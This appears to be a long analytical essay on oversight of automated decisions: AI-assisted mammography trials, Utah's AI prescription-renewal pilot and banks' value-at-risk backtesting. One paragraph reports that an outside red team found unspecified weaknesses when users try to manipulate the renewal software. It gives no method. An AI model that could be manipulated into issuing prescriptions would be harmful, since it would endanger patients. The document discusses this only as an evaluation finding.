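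Even that limit is less reassuring than it looks, because many interval cancers were invisible at screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and they could see signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share applies in Sweden, an 18% rise in all interval cancers could mean a rise of nearly 60% in those a radiologist might have caught. The trial's best estimate is that interval cancers fell, but a larger trial would have to confirm it.

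Gommers and colleagues also report sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the other group, a statistically significant difference. But sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some of the extra ones would never have caused harm.

### Cancers that might never have caused harm

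Some cancers grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else without noticing them. Finding one is called *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy. Screening in MASAI's AI group found 76 more cancers, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared in that time. Finding them early probably helped if they would have appeared later, but not if they would never have appeared.

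The types of cancer give some reason for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread and might never do so. Nearly all of these were in the milk ducts, and each group had three of the least aggressive duct cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the results to suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which usually grows slowly, so the panel's reading may be too favourable.

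The next round of screening should help settle the matter. If the software found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time. Kristina Lång, MASAI's senior author, told The ASCO Post that researchers still need to study later rounds and cost-effectiveness.

### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

The largest study of AI in everyday screening is PRAIM, which Eisemann and colleagues ran at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. It analysed data from 461,818 women and used software from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff were among the paper's co-authors. Two radiologists still read every scan, so PRAIM tested adding AI to the two-reader rule rather than relaxing the rule, as MASAI did.

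Vara's software labelled 57% of the scans "normal". It also alerted radiologists if they had passed a scan that it rated highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the software, compared with 5.7 when neither did. That is an increase of 17.6%, with slightly fewer recalls.

However, the scans were not randomly assigned. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the software, often after seeing its label. Some read the "normal" scans with it and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The scans they read without AI were therefore more likely to show cancer. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of 8%, so more than half of the reported benefit comes from a statistical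 correction that the researchers devised after discovering the problem.

The correction was sensible, and the researchers' checks suggested that it worked. But an observational study can correct only for recorded differences. If a radiologist glanced at a "normal" scan, thought it looked odd and opened it in her usual program, the correction would not account for that choice. In MASAI, random assignment made the groups similar in all such ways, apart from chance differences.

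PRAIM also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. It found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the extra cancers were in situ, compared with less than a third in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have figures on interval cancers, which they said would take two or three years of follow-up.

### When radiologists defer to the software

A radiologist who trusts the program too much is hardly a separate check on it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

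Radiologists in the screening studies deferred less to the software, at least when it flagged a scan. In MASAI, they recalled only 39% of the women whose scans the software had put in its top risk group, despite instructions to recall nearly all of them. In PRAIM, they rejected slightly more than half of the 2,233 alerts they saw about scans they had just judged normal. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

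Deferring to a "normal" label is more dangerous, because nobody orders a test that would expose the mistake. PRAIM's figures allow a rough check, since the software labelled every scan but only its users saw the label while reading. Among scans labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 when at least one of them was using the software, and 25 in 107,164 when neither was. At the rate without the software, they would have found 36 in the first group. The shortfall of 16 is only just statistically significant, and it could reflect which scans radiologists chose to read with AI. They also referred about 5% of the normal-labelled scans for discussion in both groups, which does not suggest blind trust. Even if deference explains the whole shortfall, the alerts helped radiologists find far more than 16 cancers.

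In MASAI, a low score weakened two safeguards, because it removed the second reader and led the remaining one to expect no cancer. The researchers wanted the scores to influence radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and look harder at high-risk ones. But if the program consistently scored one type of cancer too low, this would be a common-cause failure. One possible example is lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the other group. The difference may well be due to chance, but is worth checking in larger trials.

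### Other products, other countries and new versions

MASAI tested one program on one make of X-ray machine in one part of Sweden, and nearly all of its radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening scans. The researchers did not record ethnicity. PRAIM addresses some of these limits, with 119 radiologists and five makes of machine, but it also tested only one company's software.

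A British trial called EDITH should answer more of the question. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), a trial registry entry, EDITH will cover 660,000 women at about 30 centres, and each centre will use one of several approved AI programs, chosen at random. One group of women will have the usual two human readers. In a second group, AI will replace the second reader and check each scan after a person has read it. In a third, AI will read each scan first and send it to one or two human readers, as in MASAI. Comparing the last two groups may show whether seeing the AI's opinion first makes radiologists less careful.

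EDITH's researchers want to know whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women without causing more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They will follow interval cancers for three years but will do their main analysis before those figures are ready. Early results may therefore look good before anyone knows whether the software misses more of the dangerous cancers.

Trials also take years, and companies replace their software sooner. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists already catch, but no better at recognising those they miss. It gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, while the share for interval cancers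 stayed at about 45%.

A screening programme can test a new version on old scans with known outcomes, within days and without risk to anyone. The scans stay the same whichever version reads them, whereas a different decision by a Waymo car in a replayed journey would have changed what everyone else did next. The test would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores, so someone would still have to monitor recalls and interval cancers after each update.

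### One radiologist or none

MASAI supports using one radiologist instead of two on scans that the software scores as lower risk, which were about 92% of the total. It does not support removing radiologists entirely, because at least one read every scan. AJMC (2026) reports that Jessie Gommers, MASAI's lead author, made the same point about replacing staff. The result means little for American clinics that already use one reader, because adopting MASAI's method would require them to add a second reader for the riskiest scans.

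Some European programmes relaxed the rule before MASAI's final result. Since late 2021 the Capital Region of Denmark has let a single radiologist read scans that AI scores as low risk. Radiologists there found 17% more cancers than in earlier years with about a third less reading, though other changes over that time may have contributed. Capio Sankt Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, replaced one of the two readers of each scan with AI after a study there found that one radiologist and AI together detected slightly more cancers than two radiologists.

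Britain has not changed its rule. The EDITH trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, and the National Health Service will change its process only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present process, according to 张 (2026) in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a Xinhua news agency report. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not fix the immediate shortage of radiologists.

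As of December 2026, no regulator appears to allow a breast screening programme to clear women without a radiologist looking at their scans. American regulations require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. In 2022, however, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for chest X-ray software that reports some normal X-rays without a radiologist.

The closest evidence for mammograms is Eisemann and colleagues' calculation of what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the scans that the software labelled normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, because radiologists found many more cancers through the alerts than they would have missed by skipping the scans labelled normal. But radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans labelled normal. At that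 rate, if Britain left the same share of its scans unread, about 200 women a year would be told they were clear when a radiologist would have found their cancer. Other women would gain from the alerts, but a programme could keep the alerts and still have one person read every scan.

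## The doctor's signature on prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has agreed to let software renew some prescriptions before any doctor sees the request, provided that it first does well under supervision. The pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. Breast screening programmes that use AI still have a radiologist look at every scan. Utah has mostly counted how often doctors agree with the software, which is weaker evidence than the Swedish MASAI trial's count of the cancers that breast screening missed.

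### Why prescribing takes a licence

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Patients cannot easily tell whether a drug is right for them, and whoever sells it has a reason to say that it is. States require years of training and examinations before they license a doctor, which addresses lack of skill. They can also take the licence away for bad practice, which discourages doctors from putting their own interests first.

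A patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for ten years needs a doctor's signature to go on taking it, though often nothing has changed. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that every renewal calls for a fresh decision about the dose, side effects, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. Without one, it says, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Requiring a signature therefore also forces an occasional check-up, much as limits on driving hours force truckers to stop.

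Unlike a red arrow, the signature rule can itself make people ill, because a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of pills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. Only some of those deaths involve a missing signature. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from "friction" in getting a prescription, but he included people who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals won't help them. Still, the rule's cost, *c* in the basic inequality, includes some damage to health as well as the doctor's fee and the patient's time.

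### What the sandbox waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and lets it run a regulatory sandbox. The Office can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces it also signs. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which, despite its title, all three parties signed in October 2025. For 12 months, the Division would not treat the renewal of a Utah resident's existing prescription by Doctronic's software as unlicensed practice. The agreement also relaxed some rules for remote care, such as the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. All other state and federal law still applied.

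Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these physicians as responsible for what the software does and says that the licensing standards for them are "untouched". The agreement does not fully support this, because in it the Division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. Once doctors stop checking renewals beforehand, the named physician could be someone who never saw the request and whose licence is not at risk.

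Few doctors would lend their names without the promise. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) makes a similar point about pharmacists, who could break professional rules by filling a prescription that no physician had approved. It praises the sandbox for settling responsibility in advance. But the threat to the doctor's licence was one of the rule's protections, and the agreement partly removes that threat.

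### How a renewal works

The patient opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside service, and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches hers. Next it searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it refers her to a doctor.

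Otherwise it asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, new illnesses, recent laboratory tests, and any other medicines or supplements. It compares her answers with medical guidelines, then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

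A doctor with forty renewals to sign at the end of the day probably won't ask every question, but a program will present them all every time. The program has only the patient's typed answers, though, so it could miss shortness of breath or weight loss that a doctor might notice. A patient who wants her pills can also guess which answers will get them.

The software may not start a treatment or change a dose. It may not renew controlled substances, such as opioids, or injected drugs. That leaves about 190 medicines it can renew, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192.

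### From approval beforehand to spot checks

For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals directly and physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The signed agreement requires physicians to review every case in the middle phase, and state officials wrote in April 2026 that random sampling would begin only in the last phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the middle phase as a check of 10% of cases.

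Checking renewals afterwards is a sensible intermediate step because most mistakes with these drugs cause harm over days or weeks. A physician who reviews a renewal the next morning can usually phone the patient before much has gone wrong, whereas a driver can't undo a bad left turn. In the sampling phase, however, physicians would not review at least nine out of ten mistaken renewals unless the patient or pharmacist noticed something.

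The Office has since made the first phase harder to complete. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each drug on the list. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the Office must still approve the move. Renewals of allergy tablets, for example, will no longer count as evidence about blood thinners. If the groups match the classes in the agreement's drug list, of which there are at least nine, Doctronic will need at least 2,250 prescriptions in total.

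### The study of urgent care

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. In about 90 cases, the software and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis but still recommended compatible treatment. Many minor illnesses call for rest and the same painkiller, so agreement on treatment was an easy test to pass. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they preferred the software's performance in 36.1%.

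Another limitation of the study is that it tested urgent care, which deals with new complaints such as a sore throat, rather than renewals. A renewal depends on whether a drug that has suited a patient for years still does, and finding out may require a blood test the patient has not had. A company seeking an exemption from the doctor's signature on renewals should have tested its software on renewals.

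### Five months of agreement

In May 2026, the Office published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physicians wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

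For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| | First doctor content to renew | First doctor wanted more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software referred to a doctor | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The software and the first doctor agreed on 848 requests. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the doctor on 742, because most requests are fine. The 258 requests that the doctor did not think were ready matter more. The software recommended renewing 65 of them, or one in four, and the signature is meant to prevent those renewals.

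A second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had disagreed with. Across all cases, at least one of the two agreed with the software 97% of the time. By that measure, the software wrongly recommended about 22 renewals in every 1,000 requests, or one in ten of those that were not ready. But this method meant that the second opinion could raise the software's score but not lower it. Two doctors who each approved 91% of renewals at random would produce at least one approval 99.2% of the time. A fairer check would also send the second physician some renewals that the first had approved.

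*Doc in a Box* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post, calls the results "very reasonable", and they may be. State officials report in Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. If so, 91% may be about as high as any doctor would score. Establishing this would require two doctors to judge the same randomly chosen requests without seeing the software's recommendation or each other's judgments.

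### Why agreement is not accuracy

The reviewers were physicians employed by Doctronic. They knew what their employer hoped to find, and many of the cases were matters of judgement, so even honest reviewers could have been biased. The Office has commissioned an independent review.

The reviewing physicians also worked from the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient left out a hospital visit, the physician might see a record that looked complete and approve the same mistaken renewal. Because both errors would come from the same incomplete record, this is a form of common-cause failure, and having more reviewers read that record would not remove it.

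A physician who sees the software's recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it, just as the radiologists in Cologne often accepted wrong recommendations. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, raised this problem of "automation bias" in a letter about the pilot. Doctronic's physicians did question 9% of the renewals, but nobody knows how many they would have questioned without the software's advice.

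An agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally, so asking for one more blood test before renewing a cholesterol drug counts as much as stopping a renewal that could cause a fatal bleed. Doctronic therefore rated the risk in each disagreement on a published scale. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, none of the cases reported in roughly the first three months rated worse than "minor-to-moderate". That is reassuring, but the ratings cover only the mistakes the physicians caught.

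Testers could measure those directly by inventing patients with hidden problems, such as failing kidneys or a recent change of drug at a hospital, and counting how often the software finds them. They could give the same cases to doctors who renew prescriptions in the ordinary way. These tests wouldn't show how real patients fare, so the Office would also need to compare hospital admissions among Doctronic's users with those among similar patients elsewhere.

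### What 250 or 1,250 harmless renewals would prove

If nobody is harmed in the first 250 cases, then by the rule of three the true rate of harm is below 3/250, or 1.2%, with 95% confidence. If nobody is harmed in the first 1,250, it is below 0.24%, or about one in 417. But if the rate were one in 10,000, which would mean 100 injuries in a million renewals, there would be no injuries in 1,250 cases about 88% of the time.

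Even these figures overstate the evidence for the software's reliability. In the first 250 cases, a physician approves each renewal before the patient receives it, so a clean record would reflect the work of both the software and the physician. Only the next 1,000 cases test what happens when the prescription goes out before the review, and a clean record in those cases alone would put the rate below 0.3%. Somebody would still review each of those renewals soon afterwards, so until the sampling phase the pilot gathers no direct evidence about renewals that no doctor ever sees.

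Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician. If the signature costs that much and a harmful renewal costs $100,000 (an invented figure), the signature is worth keeping if the software's own mistakes cause harm more than about once in 2,600 renewals. Showing a lower rate would take around 7,700 renewals without harm. Fewer would be needed if waiting for a doctor often left patients without their drugs, which the pilot ought to measure. After three months, the Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

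Doctronic must report adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware", but a patient who collapses three months after a renewal may never think to tell the company, so the harm may go unreported.

### Legion Health's pass marks

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often its software agrees with physicians, but sets no minimum scores. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set minimum scores. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's software to agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, which physicians approve in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards.

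That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test. It would average 30 disagreements in the second, so it would almost certainly fail. Doctronic's results, whether 91% or 97%, would have missed both marks, though the two companies may not count disagreements in the same way. Legion's task is also narrower, because it handles only maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety and must refer anyone who is pregnant or shows signs of mania or suicidal thoughts.

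Pass marks stop officials from deciding afterwards that whatever score a company achieved was good enough. But they also give a company's own physicians a stronger reason to agree, because a fifth objection could delay the whole product, so pass marks work best when someone other than the company employs the reviewers.

A company can also change its software between phases. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious referrals. The cases reviewed so far would then come from an older, more cautious version. The Office has said it is in no hurry to see fewer referrals.

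### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

The Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the Board's 14 members wrote to the Office calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected that nobody had consulted the Board and that financial motives had overridden the duty to protect patients.

State officials refused the next day. They replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They also noted that the Board is only advisory and suggested that its members should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

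The reply was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, because patients have much the same protection as before as long as a physician approves each renewal. But the members were objecting to the plan to remove that approval later, and requiring it in the first phase does not justify removing it afterward.

In June, the American College of Physicians urged the Board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals in the later phases until independent evidence showed they were safe. It argued that agreement rates alone could not show this. It wanted tests in varied groups of patients, including tests of whether the software misses important problems or wrongly refuses people their drugs.

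Doctors have a financial stake in the result too, since renewals bring them paid visits, but some of their warnings proved correct. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several drugs on Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them. The Office's experts had allowed flecainide before launch, but the Office has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

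Relations between the Office and the Board have improved. They now have a joint working group, and officials have asked for the Board's help with about 40 proposals for new pilots.

### Whether the software needs the full medical record

Critics also complained that Doctronic does not require a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have supplied, but it does not reliably show blood tests, a new diagnosis, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The Office considered the complaint in its May 2026 memorandum.

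The Office mainly argued that Doctronic should be compared with the ways patients already get prescriptions. Emergency doctors and doctors on telehealth websites often prescribe without a full record. Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. In ordinary clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little individual review. Requiring full records would therefore hold Doctronic to a standard that, in the Office's words, is "not currently met by several conventional channels".

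The Office then conceded much of the case against this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember her, but software that exchanges text messages with her can do neither. Doctronic's pilot also covers long-term illness, where records matter most because changes over time show whether a drug is still suitable. The closest comparison is the doctor with a queue of requests, and the Office admitted that there is limited national data on how carefully such doctors review each one.

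The Office considered requiring either the record or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, recommending them and noting why patients declined, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It chose to recommend them, arguing that a requirement would shut out people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But those patients could have taken the free appointment, so the requirement would have excluded only people who would not or could not do either. The memorandum does not estimate how many there are.

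The Office also argued that full records would add little safety because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list appears to include some of these medicines. Metformin and statins are both on it, and the Office cited kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins when explaining why records are useful. Later in the same memorandum, it proposed requiring recent laboratory results before the software could renew certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

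Those proposals are better than the argument they weaken. For the blood thinners, the software would also have to ask about bleeding, head symptoms and planned operations, and refer the patient if she reported any of them. She would need to see a physician after about 90 days and have her case reviewed twice a year. The software could not renew short courses of steroids. Rules for particular drugs put the burden on the patients at most risk, and somebody renewing an allergy tablet could avoid it.

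### Who pays for a mistake

The agreement leaves patients free to sue and obliges Doctronic to cover any claims against the state. However, the Office found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service disclaiming the company's liability for malpractice. Other terms denied that using the service created a doctor–patient relationship and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. These terms could have discouraged an injured patient from suing, whether or not a court would have enforced them.

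In May, four months after launch, the Office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and stop applying the limit to renewals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor quoted by TechTarget, had already called the contract unclear about who would be responsible for injuries. The Office now forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. They must also either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Self-insurance is the weak part, because a young company may not have enough money to pay for a serious injury.

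Liability affects safety as well as compensation. A company that earns money from renewals but does not pay for the harm they cause has a reason to refer fewer patients to doctors.

The Office also received a report from an outside "red team", testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The testers found possible weaknesses when users try to manipulate the software. The Office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that firm blocks prevent the software from supplying controlled substances. Excluding those drugs removes the most obvious reason to cheat, but prescription rules also exist for atypical patients, such as one who hides a side effect because she fears losing her medicine. The public summary does not describe the weaknesses, so outsiders can't judge how much skill exploiting them would take.

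### New pilots and outside evaluators

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three additions. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health will issue new prescriptions for acne creams. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually provide care without human review.

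Nolla's permission goes further than Doctronic's by letting the software make the diagnosis itself, from photographs of the face and answers to set questions, whereas a renewal rests on a doctor's earlier diagnosis. A physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, physicians will review prescriptions daily after the software has issued them, and later they will check a weekly sample. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations, the same kind of evidence Doctronic offered.

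Here it may be enough, because the software can choose only from approved treatments and must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. The usual harm from a poor choice of cream is a rash. Because *H* is so small, the inequality allows a much higher error rate than it would for a blood thinner, and acne is a more sensible place than heart disease to start unsupervised prescribing.

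The state has also begun to rely less on what companies report about themselves. Independent auditors and academic health organisations are to examine the software's decisions and test its safeguards, and outside evaluators will have to vet new proposals before approval. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the Office has signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back. These measures answer part of the American College of Physicians' objection, but only if the evaluators can publish results the companies dislike.

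### The federal question and the current phase

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves several federal questions open, including whether the software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and whether federal law reserves prescribing for licensed humans. The Office says that its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That lets the companies operate for now, but it is not an exemption, and a later administration could take a different view.

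Doctronic said in the summer of 2026 that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Its agreement was due to end that October unless the Office extended it. As of December, neither an extension nor the start of the next phase appears to be public. If the pilot never left its first phase, a physician approved every renewal it issued, and Utah still doesn't know how the software performs without that approval.

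## Banks' own risk models and automated trading

Bank supervisors can check a risk model every trading day by comparing the bank's loss with the model's forecast, whereas Utah officials may never hear about a patient harmed by an unchecked prescription. These daily checks made banks' own models good candidates for relief from fixed rules, and supervisors granted it in the 1990s. In automated trading, regulators instead added rules as computers replaced people, because a faulty program can lose money much faster than a person can.

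### Why supervisors accepted banks' own models

Capital rules make a bank fund part of its business with shareholders' money, called *capital*, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Without these rules, bankers tend to hold too little capital. They underestimate rare losses, and they have an incentive to do so because shareholders keep the profits of good years, while depositors or taxpayers may pay for a collapse.

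The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes standards that national authorities then put into law. Its first accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital worth 8% of their assets, with each class of asset weighted by a fixed figure for its risk. In April 1993 the Committee proposed fixed capital requirements for trading losses too. Banks complained that these were inflexible, according to FX Markets' *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models*. In 1996 the Committee let banks use their own models instead if their supervisors approved.

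Banks had a good argument for using their own models. Under the 1988 accord, a bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan, whether the borrower was a solid manufacturer or a struggling airline. If the manufacturer paid 5% interest and the airline 9%, lending to the airline brought in nearly twice as much on the same capital. Fixed weights therefore reward banks for picking the riskiest assets in each class, whereas a good model would assign more capital to the airline loan. A wrong weight also distorts every bank's choices at once. Before 2008, the standard weights for top-rated mortgage securities were very low, and banks bought a great many of these securities.

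Regulators sometimes doubt their own formulas. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* quotes Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), as sceptical that a complex standard formula can accurately measure operational risk, which includes losses from fraud and failed systems.

### Value at risk and the 250-day test

*Value at risk* is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, chosen share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at 99% confidence, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The model estimates this figure from the bank's positions and from past price movements.

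The 1996 rules set a bank's capital requirement at its ten-day value at risk multiplied by at least three. If daily price movements are independent, likely losses grow with the square root of time, so a one-day figure of $10 million becomes about $32 million over ten days. With a multiplier of three, the bank needs about $95 million of capital.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) describes how supervisors check the model. Each quarter, the bank looks back over the past year, about 250 trading days, and counts the days on which it lost more than the one-day figure. An accurate 99% model should have 2.5 of these breaches on average. The Committee divided the possible results into three zones:

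| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if losses breach the model on 1% of days | On 2% of days | On 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model in the green zone does not increase the bank's capital requirement. In the yellow zone, the multiplier rises with each breach unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The Committee put the burden of proof on the bank because a supervisor can rarely prove that a model is wrong. In the red zone, the multiplier rises to four almost automatically, which means about $32 million more capital for the bank in the example. A bank in this zone must also start improving its model at once, and in the worst cases the supervisor can forbid the bank to use it.

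The number of breaches also depends on what counts as a loss. A bank that loses $11 million on its positions but earns $2 million in fees the same day reports a loss of $9 million, which would not breach a $10 million limit. Trading during the day can also distort the count in either direction. The Committee therefore urged banks to run the test both with their actual results and with the results they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged.

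### Why weak models often pass

Suppose losses breach a model on 2% of days, twice the permitted rate. The chance that it has no more than four breaches in a year is the sum of its chances of having none, one, two, three and four:

0.6% + 3.3% + 8.3% + 14.0% + 17.7% = 43.9%.

A model that is wrong twice as often as it should be falls in the green zone about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary doesn't solve the problem, because if the yellow zone began at three breaches, this model would pass only 12% of the time but 46% of accurate models would fail. Four years of data would cut the weak model's chance of passing to about 10%, but by then the bank would probably have changed both its positions and its model.

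The Committee acknowledged this and set the penalties so that a higher multiplier would roughly make up for a value at risk that was too low. If daily results follow a bell curve and losses exceed a model's value at risk on 2% of days, that value at risk is about 12% too low. The model's multiplier would average 3.32 across all the zones, compared with 3.05 for an accurate model, so the bank would hold only about 4% less capital than it should.

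The penalties are much less effective against a badly wrong model. If a model's value at risk is half what it should be, losses exceed it on about 12% of days and the bank is almost certain to land in the red zone. Its multiplier then rises from three to four, but four times half the correct figure is only two-thirds of the capital an honest bank holds. The multiplier cannot deter such a bank, so a supervisor has to order it to fix the model or stop using it.

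The zones also don't account for the size of breaches, although the Committee told supervisors to worry more about large ones. Suppose a position earns a little on most days but loses $500 million on one day in 500. Its value at risk at 99% is zero, since losses come on fewer than 1% of days, and it would take five such losses in a year to leave the green zone. The backtest also doesn't check the ten-day figure that sets the bank's capital. A year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, so an accurate model would have a breach only about once in four years.

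### Mortgage losses and the London Whale

In 2007 the Swiss bank UBS reported 29 breaches, after years without any. Its model used five years of mostly calm prices and treated top-rated securities backed by American mortgages as almost risk-free. UBS lost more than $18 billion on the American mortgage market that year. Other large banks also had far more breaches in 2007 and 2008 than their models predicted.

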